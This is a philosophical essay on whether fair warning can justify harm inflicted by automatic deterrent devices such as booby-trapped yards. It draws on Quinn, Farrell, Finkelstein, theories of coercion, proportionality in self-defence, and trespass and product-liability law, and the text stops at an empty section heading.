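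Quinn (1985), in *The Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, derives the right to punish from the right to threaten. People may protect themselves by threatening those who might attack them. Quinn imagines devices that would identify and penalize offenders without any further human decision. If people could rightly protect themselves by switching on such devices, and if ordinary punishment is morally equivalent to using them, then people may also punish offenders without the devices. On this view, punishing a criminal doesn't violate his rights because threatening him with punishment didn't violate them.

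Many philosophers reason in the opposite direction. They hold that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, so a threat is permissible only if carrying it out would be permissible. Finkelstein notes that opponents of nuclear deterrence have used this principle to condemn even the threat of retaliation.

Quinn's *Reply to Brook* (1994) states that if a person has no good moral objection to our sincerely threatening to do something bad to him, then, other things being equal, he has no good objection to our doing it. Quinn counts only threats that create a real risk that the threatener will carry them out, which excludes bluffs. A "good objection", for him, is a right to be free from the thing objected to.

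Quinn also states the principle the other way round, saying that if someone has a good objection to our carrying out a threat, he had a good objection to our making it. A reader who accepts the principle and sees nothing wrong with the sheriff's warning will therefore conclude that the sheriff may shoot, while one who thinks that a sunbather has a right not to die for sitting on a lawn will conclude that the warning already wronged him. The principle doesn't settle whether to accept both the threat and the shooting or reject both.

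Quinn doesn't accept every threat against a wrongdoer, because he thinks the right to threaten can't go further than the right of self-protection it comes from. Finkelstein suspects this limit still allows too much, since a woman may kill a man to stop him from raping her, but death is too severe a punishment for a rapist.

Quinn rejects the idea that criminals forfeit their rights. One of the philosopher Richard Brook's objections is that Quinn must be relying on it anyway, because Quinn thinks that some people may object to a threat and others may not. The yard owner has a similar problem. She may threaten a burglar but not the meter reader, and whatever explains the difference was there before she put up a sign.

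### Using people, and meaning to hurt them

Quinn didn't want to justify punishing one person merely to deter others, because he thought this would use the punished person as a means. The devices seem to avoid this problem. Their owners switch them on to deter everyone, and when a device strikes an offender, no one is choosing at that moment to make an example of him.

In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) argues against Quinn that if victims may punish because they have a right to protect themselves, the same right also allows them to punish an attacker as a means of deterring other people. Officials may do so too, in defence of the victims' right to protection. Otsuka accepts this result, but anyone who shares Quinn's worry about using people could instead take it as a reason to doubt that the right to protect oneself justifies punishment.

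Cogley argues that even if the devices are permissible, it doesn't follow that punishment is. Once someone has programmed a device and another person has broken the law, no one has a further choice about whether to inflict the harm. For that reason, as Quinn admitted, the people who deploy the devices foresee the harm but don't intend it. A judge who sends someone to prison does intend the hardship, even if only as a means to prevent crime.

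The harm from a device may not be merely foreseen. Cogley describes someone who holds up a shield and deflects a rock back at the thrower. The shield protects them just as well if the rock lands in a bush, whereas the yard owner's machine has failed if the burglar walks away unhurt. The harm would more plausibly be merely foreseen if the owner cared only that people believe the machine works, and would not bother to repair it if it broke without anyone else knowing.

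Neither answer helps Quinn much. If owners only foresee the harm, the step from devices to punishment fails for Cogley's reason. If they intend it, the devices need the same sort of justification as punishment, so Quinn can't use them as the easier case.

### An attacker who reforms

Farrell wants to defend deterrent violence without relying on desert. He agrees that people could rightly protect themselves with automatic retaliation devices, but he denies that they may also do by hand whatever they may do with a device.

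Farrell imagines two people alone on a desert island, one of whom expects the other to try to kill him. If only a device that kills any attacker would deter the other man, Farrell thinks the first man may install it and announce that he has done so. Now suppose that instead of installing the device, the first man threatens to kill the other if he attacks. The other man attacks anyway and fails, then has a complete change of heart, and there is conclusive evidence that he will never hurt anyone again. Killing him now would protect nobody, so Farrell concludes that the first man may not carry out the threat, even though he was right to make it.

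An ignored warning can still help justify harm when there is something left to protect. Farrell starts from the principle that if a wrongdoer forces an innocent person to choose between harming him and suffering harm herself, she may harm him, within rough proportion. An attack that goes unpunished may encourage others, so the principle sometimes allows her to punish him after the attack is over. Suppose the principle would justify six months' imprisonment, which would make her as safe as she was before the attack. But only two years, the sentence she had threatened, would be likely to deter a second attack. Farrell thinks she may impose the two years because she warned him.

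The attacker could reply that the defender put herself in this position, since she would have no credibility to lose if she hadn't made the threat. Farrell answers that if decent people could make threats but never carry them out, nobody would believe them after the first time, and they would be easy targets. He concludes that we should assess making a threat and enforcing it as parts of a single strategy. The strategy lowers the risk to innocent people by raising the risk to those who knowingly attack them, and Farrell thinks people may choose that distribution of risk.

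On this account, the warning lets wrongdoers know what they face and gives the threatener a reason to enforce the penalty that she would not otherwise have had. But Farrell restricts the penalty to what she would have been allowed to do in direct self-defence to stop the same offence. The sheriff may not shoot a sunbather to move him off the grass, so he may not threaten to shoot him and then do it. Similarly, the castle owner may not leave the trespasser to the crocodiles for the sake of his reputation among thieves.

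Farrell also requires that the strategy be necessary to reduce the risk to innocent people. In *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, Elzein thinks that theories like Farrell's have difficulty with this requirement, because self-defence justifies harming someone only if there are no relatively harmless alternatives, and there are many such ways to prevent crime. A padlock is the obvious alternative for the yard.

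### What the machine adds

Farrell's island suggests that automation can expand what a person may do. The owner of a device may let it kill an attacker who would have reformed after a failed attempt, but may not kill that attacker personally. Finkelstein explains that the owner has to justify only installing the device, and the hope of preventing the wrong can justify that. She argues that Alexander and Quinn, by imagining such devices, assume away the hardest question, which is how anyone could justify the later act of violence by itself.

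She shows the difference with a small calculation. Abigail wants a job and threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it. Let *p* be the chance that he applies without the threat and *q* the chance that he applies in spite of it. Let *B* be what it is worth to Abigail to stop him, and *C* what it would cost her to carry out the threat. If a machine would carry it out for her, she compares the expected benefit with the expected cost:

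(*p* − *q*) × *B* ≥ *q* × *C*

If she will have to decide again after Burt has applied, Finkelstein thinks that she should count the cost in full:

(*p* − *q*) × *B* ≥ *C*

Suppose the threat lowers the chance that he applies from 0.8 to 0.6, stopping him is worth $1,000 to her, and telling his wife would cost her $300. The benefit is $200 in both calculations. The cost is $180 with the machine, so the threat is worth making, and $300 without it, so it isn't.

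Finkelstein proposes a moral version of the second calculation, in which the expected good of a threat must outweigh the full wrong of carrying it out. The sheriff's threat fails this test because keeping people off a lawn is a small good and shooting them is a very great wrong. It could pass under the first calculation, because if he were nearly certain that everyone would leave within five minutes, *q* would be close to zero and the deaths would hardly count.

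Finkelstein's own rule has a weakness, because the chance of deterring Burt is already past when Abigail has to decide whether to tell his wife. Finkelstein relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that such a benefit can still be a reason to act, and she accepts that people who reject his theory will reject hers. They will probably conclude that Abigail should say nothing and that the sheriff shouldn't fire.

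It is acceptable to multiply a harm by its probability before the event. Engineers do this when they build a bridge that someone will eventually fall from, but they would catch the person if they could. The sheriff deliberately makes himself unable to stop the gun because he expects that he would want to stop it.

The best reason to build a machine that nobody can stop is that people will believe its threat. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the system made the threat of retaliation credible, but would have left little chance to override it once something triggered it. An attacker could not hope that the survivors would decide against retaliating. If that prevented a war, the benefit was very great.

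But the benefit comes from deterrence, so anyone who claims it has to show that a machine with an off switch would have deterred noticeably less, and that the difference is worth the harm in the cases where she would have been right to use the switch. That may be possible on Farrell's island, where the device is the only thing that works. It is very unlikely in a suburban yard, because a burglar who reads the sign doesn't know whether the owner can turn off the machine from her phone. If she leaves out the switch, the sign will keep out about as many people, and she won't be able to turn off the machine to help those who come in anyway.

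## Who may attach a penalty to crossing a line

In Alexander's examples, the castles and courthouse lawns belong to somebody, and the people the machines kill have no right to be there. His argument from fair warning is hard to defend without that assumption.

A man tapes a notice to a lamp post announcing that he will punch anyone who walks down Mill Street after noon. The lettering is large, he means it, and taking the next street adds only a minute. A woman reads the notice and walks down Mill Street at one o'clock. He punches her and tells her she was warned.

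Nobody would accept this as an answer, though she could have avoided the punch more easily than most trespassers could avoid a trap. The trouble with his reply is that it proves too much:

1. Anyone who had fair notice of a harm, and could easily have avoided it, has no complaint when it happens to her.
2. Anyone can give fair notice that he will harm people who do a certain thing, whatever the thing is.
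3. Most things are easy not to do. Nearly everybody can manage without a particular street, a green hat or a remark about the weather.
4. So anyone can remove other people's complaint about being harmed for almost anything, simply by announcing the harm first.

The conclusion is absurd, because we would hardly be free to do something if any stranger could take that freedom away with a written notice. The second and third premises are clearly true, so the first must be false.

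A defender of the first premise could replace "easily" with "reasonably", and say that nobody can reasonably expect the woman to give up a street she is entitled to use. This change gives the right answer in her case, but only because "reasonably" now includes a judgement about entitlement. Going round would have taken her a minute, while the man who climbed into the yard for his drone might have had to wait ten minutes on the doorstep for the owner. If only the amount of trouble mattered, he would have the stronger complaint.

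The man on Mill Street might also point out that he never stopped her from using the street. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, describes a similar case in which Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Brown can still go to Malibu, and he can still avoid a beating, but he can no longer do both. White thinks the threat is objectionable because it shifts to Brown the responsibility for making sure that Green doesn't assault him. Green ought not to beat Brown up wherever Brown goes, and Brown shouldn't have to prevent it. If Brown goes to Malibu and Green beats him, "you were warned" amounts to blaming Brown for failing to prevent the assault.

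### Goldman's example

Alan Goldman used this kind of objection in *The Paradox of Punishment* (1979), where he argues that a wrongdoer forfeits only the rights he has violated, or an equivalent set. According to the outline in Pomona College's *Goldman on combined theories*, the passage about warnings answers the suggestion that guilty people accept their punishment voluntarily, so it needn't be equivalent to the crime. Goldman imagines warning you that he will assault you if you say anything he believes to be false. You could avoid the assault by keeping quiet, but he thinks the warning does nothing to justify it. He says the same about a society that warns that it will cut off thieves' hands. Once a harm has been justified on other grounds, "adequate warning is normally a further necessary condition".

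Alexander replies in a note to *The Doomsday Machine* that the first example is irrelevant because it doesn't comply with his wrongful act principle, since people have a right to say things that Goldman believes to be false. This is a good reply, but in making it Alexander gives up the first premise of the announcement argument, because he admits that notice and an easy escape are not enough. The reply also doesn't cover the thieves, who have no right to steal. If cutting off their hands is wrong, it is because the penalty is too severe.

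The wrongful act principle also leaves out who does the harming, which matters a great deal. Suppose Goldman warns that he will hit anyone who parks on the double yellow lines outside the library. A driver who has read his warning and parks there anyway meets both of Alexander's conditions, because she had notice and had no right to park there. Yet Goldman has no more right to hit her than the man on Mill Street had to hit the woman. He couldn't even collect a £20 fine from her, though the council could.

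To attach a penalty to an act, the warner must already have a right to control that act, even if the person warned had no right to do it. For very serious wrongs, that right is widely shared. Any passer-by may order a man to drop his knife, whoever owns the pavement. For parking, only a few officials have the right, and a member of the public who takes it over claims an authority he doesn't have. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett 2024) argues that coercion, including a mugger's, is objectionable because it subordinates the victim. That would help explain why a stranger's private parking fines would be offensive even if they were small and improved the street.

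### The robber's proposal

A robber who demands "your money or your life" gives clear notice, and the victim can hand over a wallet in seconds. By the first premise, a victim who refuses and gets shot has no complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion notes that a drug company could use the same words with a patient who will die without its product.

The entry distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the half of the proposal that the hearer likes less with the baseline. For the robber, that half is "if you keep your money, I will shoot you". People who keep their money don't normally get shot, so he proposes to make her worse off than the baseline, which is a threat. For the company, it is "if you keep your money, you will not get the drug". People don't normally get drugs free, so this is an offer. If the patient had already paid for the drug, the company would be making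 a threat too.

Sometimes what people can predict conflicts with what morality requires, as when a slave's owner offers to skip a beating. In such cases, Nozick let the hearer's preference decide which of the two to use as the baseline. Michael Gorr suggested relying on the hearer's preferences in every case. That can't be right, because customers would prefer free electricity, and a company that threatened to cut them off for not paying would then be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, asked whether the speaker would leave the hearer worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating the hearer's rights. This is the most useful test for a posted line, because neither the visitor's wishes nor the owner's past behaviour can change the result.

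Some announced consequences are easy to justify. A 2026 ethics handout on Nozick's paper discusses his example of a man who tells a talkative companion, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." Nozick doesn't count this as coercion, apparently because a companion who keeps talking loses only the chance of a listener. Similarly, a visitor who ignores the sign on a locked gate and tries the handle ends up where he would have been if he had stayed in the street.

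An owner's right to control an act is not enough to justify a penalty that goes beyond withholding something of her own. White points out that a boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. The boss has a right to demand the reports but no right to damage the car. A yard owner therefore needs both a right to keep people out and a right to do what her machine does to them.

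A person may have the right to make a demand and the right to do what he threatens, but no right to use the threat to back the demand. White imagines a man who gets a date by threatening to burn the only copy of his own book manuscript. He may burn it or ask for the date, but he may not use the threat to get the date. Some theorists Kiener surveys would say that the threatened act is unduly connected to the demand. The same objection applies to a shopkeeper who bars anyone seen at a union meeting. She may have the right to turn customers away, but she is using it to control how they spend their evenings.

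A standard objection to putting morality into the baseline is that it makes the concept of coercion circular or redundant. If coercion is by definition illegitimate, calling a threat coercive can't explain why it is illegitimate. Critics of moralised theories add that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" surely coerces the gunman, although his threat is legitimate. They may well be right about the word "coercion", but neither definition helps the yard owner. The officer is entitled to shoot because the other man is holding a gun, and he would be entitled to shoot even if the man were deaf and couldn't hear the warning.

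Nozick's definition of coercion has another limitation when used to judge warnings. On his account, a person is coerced only if he gives in, so a sign coerces only the people who stay away, while its owner says "you were warned" to those who don't. It would be very strange if she wronged everyone who obeyed her sign, yet those who disobeyed it lost their right to complain.

### Whose line is it?

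The owner of a private yard cannot close it to everyone. A stranger may normally walk up the path and knock, because the law presumes that householders allow this. A notice reading "no callers" changes what the stranger may do, because the owner is entitled to withdraw that permission. The notice does not exclude a meter reader, whose permission she cannot withdraw.

A shopkeeper who invites the public in can attach conditions to the invitation, such as no dogs, but the law limits which conditions she can set. A British shop that refuses to serve people because of their race breaks the law even if a sign announces the policy, and the sign makes the breach easier to prove. If she changes the rules, she also has to give customers who are already inside time to leave, since they came in at her invitation.

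A café owner who ropes off a corner of a public square and posts a charge for crossing the rope has no more authority to do so than the man on Mill Street had. Officials can restrict the use of a square, but they have to show that the restriction is within their powers and respects people's rights. Alexander stipulates that the five hundred sunbathers on the courthouse lawn are trespassers. If they were residents protesting against the sheriff, many of us would think they had a right to be there. If they did, the sheriff's five minutes' notice would not justify even turning on the sprinklers.

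Owning land doesn't always include the right to exclude people from it. If a public right of way crosses a farm, the farmer may tell walkers to keep off the wheat but not off the path. In England and Wales, the National Parks and Access to the Countryside Act 1949 makes it an offence to post a false or misleading notice on or near a recorded public path if it is likely to deter people from using the path. But a sign can stop a right of way from arising. Under the Highways Act 1980, twenty years of open and uninterrupted public use will usually turn a track into a public right of way unless the owner shows that she didn't intend this, and a visible notice to that effect is normally enough. A sign put up in the third year preserves her right to exclude people, but one put up in the thirtieth is too late because she has already lost that right.

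If two countries claim the same valley, each may post clear signs threatening to shoot anyone who enters without its permission. At least one of them has no right to keep out a shepherd whose family has always grazed sheep there, but he can't tell which from the signs. The contested line in Gaza raises a similar problem in wartime.

Alexander discusses people who sincerely but wrongly believe they have a right to do what they are doing, among them ordinary soldiers on the wrong side of a war. He thinks a warning may make it permissible to harm them, but he isn't sure. He wonders whether the rest of us should give up something to spare them, treating their mistake as bad luck for everyone to share. In the valley, the mistake could just as well be the border guard's, so until the two countries settle whose valley it is, each has a strong reason to use only measures it could later put right,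 such as turning the shepherd back.

Danger can change who has a right to cross land, even when its ownership is undisputed. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that they had a valid claim against the owner. On a calm day he could have told them to moor elsewhere, and a "no mooring" sign would have been proper. The same sign probably would not have entitled him to cast them off in the storm.

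Nozick makes a related point about a man who will rescue a drowning stranger only for a fee. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on whether the stranger could expect a rescue anyway. What a woman may ask of the yard's owner changes in the same way if she runs into the guarded yard to escape a dog. She can then reasonably ask not to be shocked, but the machine will shock her anyway.

### What posting adds

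Even when an owner has the right to exclude people, a sign helps make it fair to punish them for entering. A hiker can wander from a public forest into a private one without noticing. The landowner may tell him to leave, and under the common law he has trespassed even if his mistake was honest. But it would be unfair to punish him for crossing a boundary he had no way of seeing.

Some legislatures have therefore made notice part of the crime. Under section 30.05 of the Texas Penal Code, a person commits criminal trespass if he enters someone else's property without the owner's effective consent after notice that entry is forbidden, or stays there without consent after notice to leave. The owner can forbid entry in person, with a fence, or with signs that intruders are likely to see. She can also paint vertical purple marks on trees or posts, at least eight inches long and an inch wide, with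 the lower end three to five feet from the ground. In forest, the marks can be no more than 100 feet apart.

The Texas trespass statute requires both that a person entered without consent and that the person had notice. Purple marks painted by a prankster in a public park don't make anyone a trespasser, because he has no authority to close the park. A landowner who leaves her forest unmarked still owns it, but a lost hiker can't be convicted of trespassing there without a fence or some other form of notice. Painting the marks doesn't let her choose the punishment, which the legislature has set, normally at up to 180 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,000. A court imposes it after hearing from the hiker. She would need authority from another source to have a machine harm him before then.

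## How much harm a warning can cover

A landowner with the right to close her land must still decide how much her machine may harm people who enter. Two limits apply to anyone who uses force. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive for the interest it protects, and necessity requires that no less harmful means would have protected that interest well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence illustrates proportionality with a case in which Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on a carpet, and Victoria can prevent the slap only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Victoria must accept the slap because killing Angela would be disproportionate.

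Suppose Victoria first says, "Touch me and I'll use this," and Angela raises her hand anyway. One view is that the warning removes the limit, because Angela could have kept her hands to herself. A more cautious view is that harm to Angela now counts for less, so Victoria may do somewhat more than before. Or the limit may stay the same, and the warning may help only with necessity, by giving Angela a way to end the quarrel before anyone gets hurt.

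### If a chance to avoid the harm were enough

Alexander takes the first of these positions when he rejects proportionality for warned wrongdoers. Oliver (2018) shows in *Liability and Culpability* that a much more ordinary line of thought leads to the same position, starting from Scanlon's idea that people should have a good opportunity to avoid harm. An attacker has an excellent opportunity, since he need only refrain from attacking. He may find that hard because he is angry or wants the money, but he can't complain about the difficulty of doing what he was already obliged to do. Oliver calls this last step the no-appeal premise.

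But this premise has the flaw that Judge Sherman found in the defence of spring guns. Under it, a thief could not object even to torture and death. It also treats a murderer and a shoplifter alike, because it assumes that neither loses anything by refraining from the crime.

The philosopher Victor Tadros replies that minor wrongs are harder to avoid over a whole lifetime than serious ones. Oliver doesn't think this works. If Tadros means that avoiding them takes more effort, he is relying on the costs that the premise excludes. If he means that people are more likely to commit them, then the more likely of two equally wicked crimes would call for a milder response, which is hard to believe. Oliver would instead discount the wrongdoer's costs by the strength of the wrongdoer's moral reasons not to act. The reason not to murder is far stronger than the reason not to trespass, so a trespasser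 keeps much more of his complaint against being harmed.

### Harm that counts for less

On this theory, someone who culpably threatens others acquires a liability, which Oliver defines as a reason to give less weight to harm that defenders do to him. He illustrates it with rough numbers. Call a broken arm a harm of 10 and a broken finger a harm of 1. If a rescuer should break a murderous attacker's arm rather than a bystander's finger, the attacker's liability must cut the weight of his injury at least tenfold. Let *H* be the harm to the intruder, *w* the weight it keeps after the discount, and *V* the harm that the defender prevents. Her action is then proportionate only if

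*w* × *H* ≤ *V*

Since *w* never falls to zero, some harms are always too great to justify. The same weighting also explains why a harm must be necessary. Suppose a villain with a poisoned pin on her thumb is about to pinch someone. A rescuer can pull off the pin, leaving the victim with a hard pinch, or kill the villain and prevent the pinch too. Either is better than letting the victim die. But killing her is wrong because, compared with removing the pin, it prevents only a pinch, and a death outweighs a pinch even when heavily discounted.

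Posting a sign does little to lower *w*, because the discount depends on how strong the person's moral reasons against the act were, as far as he could tell, and a notice about a shock gives him a self-interested reason. In one of Oliver's cases, two people walk into a park despite a warning about hazardous waste, and a rescuer can save only one. Timmy had promised his mother that he would stay out. Mikey is a convicted sex offender whom the authorities have banned from the park. Oliver would save Timmy. Both had the same warning, so the difference must be how strong a moral reason each had to stay away. But the case is about rescue, and a person can weaken his claim to be saved from a danger without giving anyone permission to create it.

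A sign can remove an excuse, however, since someone who climbs past it knows that he is trespassing. It can therefore raise the discount from nothing to whatever a knowing trespass warrants. But a sign reading "Private, keep out" does this as well as one describing the machine, and a higher voltage doesn't increase the discount.

*Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense* (Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud, 2011) examines the popular idea that a defender may harm a guilty attacker because he deserves it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that if someone deserves a harm, there is a reason to inflict it even when everyone could escape unhurt, yet a defender may not kill an attacker she could knock over instead. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud answer that desert can help make a harm permissible without being the defender's reason for inflicting it. She still needs a defensive reason, and the harm must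 still be necessary.

They suggest that guilt is one measure of proportionality. A defender who gives an attacker no more than he deserves breaches no duty to him. She may still be justified in going further, but she then wrongs him and may owe him an apology and compensation. They are unsure what should limit her beyond that point. The yard sign adds very little on this measure too, because a man who takes a lawnmower deserves much the same whether or not he has read the sign.

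Jonathan Quong doubts that an attacker's guilt affects how much force a defender may use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of two muggers, one with no excuse and the other acting under mild pressure from other people. Quong finds it hard to believe that a victim may use more force on the first than on the second. He thinks the limit depends on the importance of the threatened right. If so, a warning doesn't raise the limit by removing an intruder's excuse, since the owner's right to her yard is as important against a careless intruder as against a defiant one.

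American statutes on protective devices mostly fit the view that a warning doesn't change how much harm a device may do. The Tennessee Code Annotated's *Use of device to protect property* follows the Model Penal Code, so notice never justifies a deadly device. The Texas Penal Code's *Use of Device to Protect Property* also rules out deadly devices and doesn't mention notice. In Texas, a warning sign can at most help to show that the device was reasonable when the owner installed it.

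### Who still crosses

So far we have assumed that we know who is in the yard. But the owner has to set the machine before she knows who will enter, and a good sign should change her guess about whom it will hurt. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

If 100 people are about to cross the line, 95 of them might be able to understand the sign. The other five are small children, people who are lost in the dark, and people who can't read the language. If the sign turns back 98 per cent of those who understand it, an average of 1.9 of them still cross, along with all five who don't understand it. The machine then shocks 6.9 people on average, and the five who didn't understand the sign make up 72 per cent of them. Without a sign, all 100 would have crossed, and those five would have made up 5 per cent of the people shocked.

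If *n* is the proportion who can't understand the sign and *d* is the proportion of the rest whom it turns back, the share of uninformed people among those who cross is

*n* ÷ (*n* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *d*))

| Can't understand (*n*) | Turned back, of those who can (*d*) | Cross, out of 100 | Share of them who never understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100 | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5 | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 14.5 | 34% |
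| 5% | 98% | 6.9 | 72% |
| 1% | 98% | 3.0 | 34% |
| 20% | 98% | 21.6 | 93% |

The sign prevents 93 of the 100 shocks, so the owner should post it. But the better it works, the less safe it is to assume that whoever crosses is a knowing wrongdoer. With *n* at 5 per cent, people who never understood the sign become the majority of those who cross once it deters about 95 per cent of the rest. The share of knowing wrongdoers may be even smaller, since the two who understood could include a paramedic or a woman running from a dog.

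The five people's share of the shocks matters when she decides how strong to make the shock, but not when she decides whether to post the sign, because the machine shocks the same five either way. Suppose harm to a knowing trespasser counts at a tenth of its normal weight and harm to the five counts in full. Without the sign, the average shock has a weight of (95 × 0.1 + 5) ÷ 100, or about 0.15. With it, the average is (1.9 × 0.1 + 5) ÷ 6.9, or about 0.75. The sign reduces the total weighted harm by nearly two thirds, but the average remaining shock is about five times as hard to justify.

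Many philosophers would apply a stricter test to the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to some harm, from wide proportionality, which limits how much may be done to people who are not. Harming people who are not liable must achieve a considerably greater good. Shocking five harmless people to stop two thieves fails that test unless the shocks are trivial. The owner can fairly reply that the sign works partly because people believe the machine will shock them, so some of the 93 who turned back count in the machine's favour. But she would have to show that a loud alarm would have turned back noticeably fewer.

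The machine can also make mistakes. Suppose it uses a camera to let in anyone on a list, and 200 invited guests arrive over the same period. If it fails to recognise 2 per cent of them, it shocks four more people. The sign doesn't deter them, because they rightly believe it isn't meant for them. The machine now shocks about eleven people, nine of whom were invited or didn't understand the warning. Better software may not help as much as she hopes. If the software can recognise small children and spares four of the five people who didn't understand the warning, but still misidentifies four guests, the machine shocks about seven people, five of whom were invited or didn't understand the warning.

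A defender who hurts someone by mistake does not always wrong them. *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (Bolinger 2020) compares two cases. Alex follows a woman into an alley at night and rushes at her, meaning only to scare her, and she tasers him. Alishan holds out his hand to a dignitary, who tasers him because a normally reliable source has wrongly called him an assassin. Most people think that only Alishan has been wronged. Bolinger explains the difference by saying that Alex signaled aggression. A community may let defenders rely on such a signal if everyone knows what it means and can typically avoid giving it without undue burden, and if the defender can't easily get better evidence.

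Crossing a posted line does not seem to be a signal of this kind, because toddlers can't be expected to avoid it and an owner with a camera and a loudspeaker could ask the visitor what he wants. The misread guest is in Alishan's position, since nothing he chose to do marked him as an intruder. Even when a signal meets all the conditions, and so can cover an honest mistake about the person, Bolinger permits only as much force as would have been permissible against a real attacker.

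### Safer design comes before a warning

Product law has long dealt with people who don't act on warnings. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court considered the case of Roberto Martinez, who was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A red and yellow label, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, told him never to do this. Martinez thought the rim was a 16-inch one because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the steel-wired edge that holds a tyre to the rim, but didn't claim that the label was inadequate. Competitors were using the stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making his tyre.

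Goodrich replied that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. An older *Restatement* comment supported this argument, but the court rejected it and upheld Martinez's compensation, relying on section 2, comment l, of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that comment, a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. According to the comment, people may never receive a warning, may not be paying attention, or may not care enough to obey it. These reasons also apply to visitors to the yard.

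The *Restatement* describes a worker who slips while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the compactor. The truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. A warning can't keep someone from slipping, but a guard over the blade might have saved his foot.

Under comment l, an adequate warning is also normally enough when no safer design is reasonably available. The Texas Supreme Court treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh. The dissenting justices would have held that the label made the tyre reasonably safe, and they pointed out that few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. But if a label is very effective, accidents will be rare, and most of them will happen to people who, like Martinez, thought the warning didn't apply to what they were doing.

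Some American authorities still follow the older comment, and *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article by South Carolina lawyers, describes an obvious conflict between it and the newer one. The European Union has settled the matter in its new directive on defective products, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Under the directive's preamble (Council of the EU, 2024), a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable lapses of concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children.

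If anything, the rule should be stricter for the yard owner than for Goodrich, because Martinez got some benefit from the tyre, while visitors get nothing from the machine. The yard owner may object that her machine, unlike a tyre, is meant to hurt people and would be useless if it couldn't shock them. A manufacturer need not make its product useless to make it safe. But she needs a way to keep people out, and a padlock does that.

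### The five machines

The machine that locks the inner gate is easy to justify, because even a guest whom the camera fails to recognise only has to ring the bell. The owner also has to compare any harsher design with this safer one.

A report to the police has more serious consequences, but an officer decides what happens next, and a lost child may be better off if the officer visits. A fine is harder to defend, even if the owner has the authority to impose one, because it takes money from people who never understood the sign. She can refund it, though, once she learns of the mistake.

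Someone who sets up a machine to shock people can't undo a shock or know who will set off the machine, so she should choose a level she could defend inflicting on a toddler. Farmers' electric fences occasionally shock a child, and few people object, but the pulse is brief, the child can back away from the wire, and the farmer has few other practical ways to hold cattle. A machine that shocks people after they have crossed a painted line has none of these points in its favour.

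The owner might say that she had no milder means that night because there was no padlock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who destroys his own Taser while someone is attacking him, leaving himself only a gun. He seems to have violated the necessity requirement, and deliberately leaving the Taser at home may be no better. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks that such earlier choices count against a defender only when the person she harms is not culpable, and that even then they just make the harm harder to justify. If most of the people who get shocked never understood the sign, the owner's failure to buy a padlock does count against her.

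A machine that shoots exceeds the limit on harm whether or not a sign warns of it. The Iowa Code's *Defense of property* (2013) permits reasonable force but does not authorise unattended spring guns or traps, and it makes no exception for those with a posted warning.

She could also use several measures in stages, starting with a light and a recorded voice, then the lock, then a message to her phone, then a call to the police. At each stage, she should ask whether the extra protection is worth the extra harm, as with the poisoned pin. Anyone who leaves when the voice tells them to would avoid the later measures.

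But the steps select people the way the sign does. Suppose the voice turns back three of the five who missed the sign and half of the two who ignored it. That leaves about three people, two of whom still don't understand what is happening. They might be a toddler and a deaf man, or someone who has fallen and can't get up. Staying put is poor evidence of defiance, so she should look at the camera before she lets the machine do anything worse.

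## What adequate notice requires

A toddler or a deaf man who is still in a guarded yard when the recorded warning ends never had a real chance to leave. The owner can fairly say that no warning works for everybody. How hard she has to try to warn people depends on what notice is supposed to get them to do.

In English law, a warning does not by itself free an occupier of premises from liability to an injured visitor unless it was "enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe" (Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, section 2(4)(a)). In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), Lord Denning explained the rule with the example of a house that visitors can reach only by a rotten footbridge. Before the Act, the owner could avoid liability by putting up a notice that the bridge was dangerous. Now that notice is not enough, because even a visitor who believes it has to cross the bridge. If there is a safe bridge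 a hundred yards away and the notice directs visitors to it, the notice is enough.

The Act protects people who have permission to be there. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1984 requires less for trespassers, and reasonable steps to warn or discourage them can be enough. But both Acts were written for hazards like rotten planks, which most occupiers don't want on their property. An owner who installs a machine in order to hurt people has a weak claim to a lower standard than one whose bridge has rotted. So we can also apply Denning's question to her sign and ask whether someone who wants to stay unhurt could do so by relying on it.

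### Reaching the person

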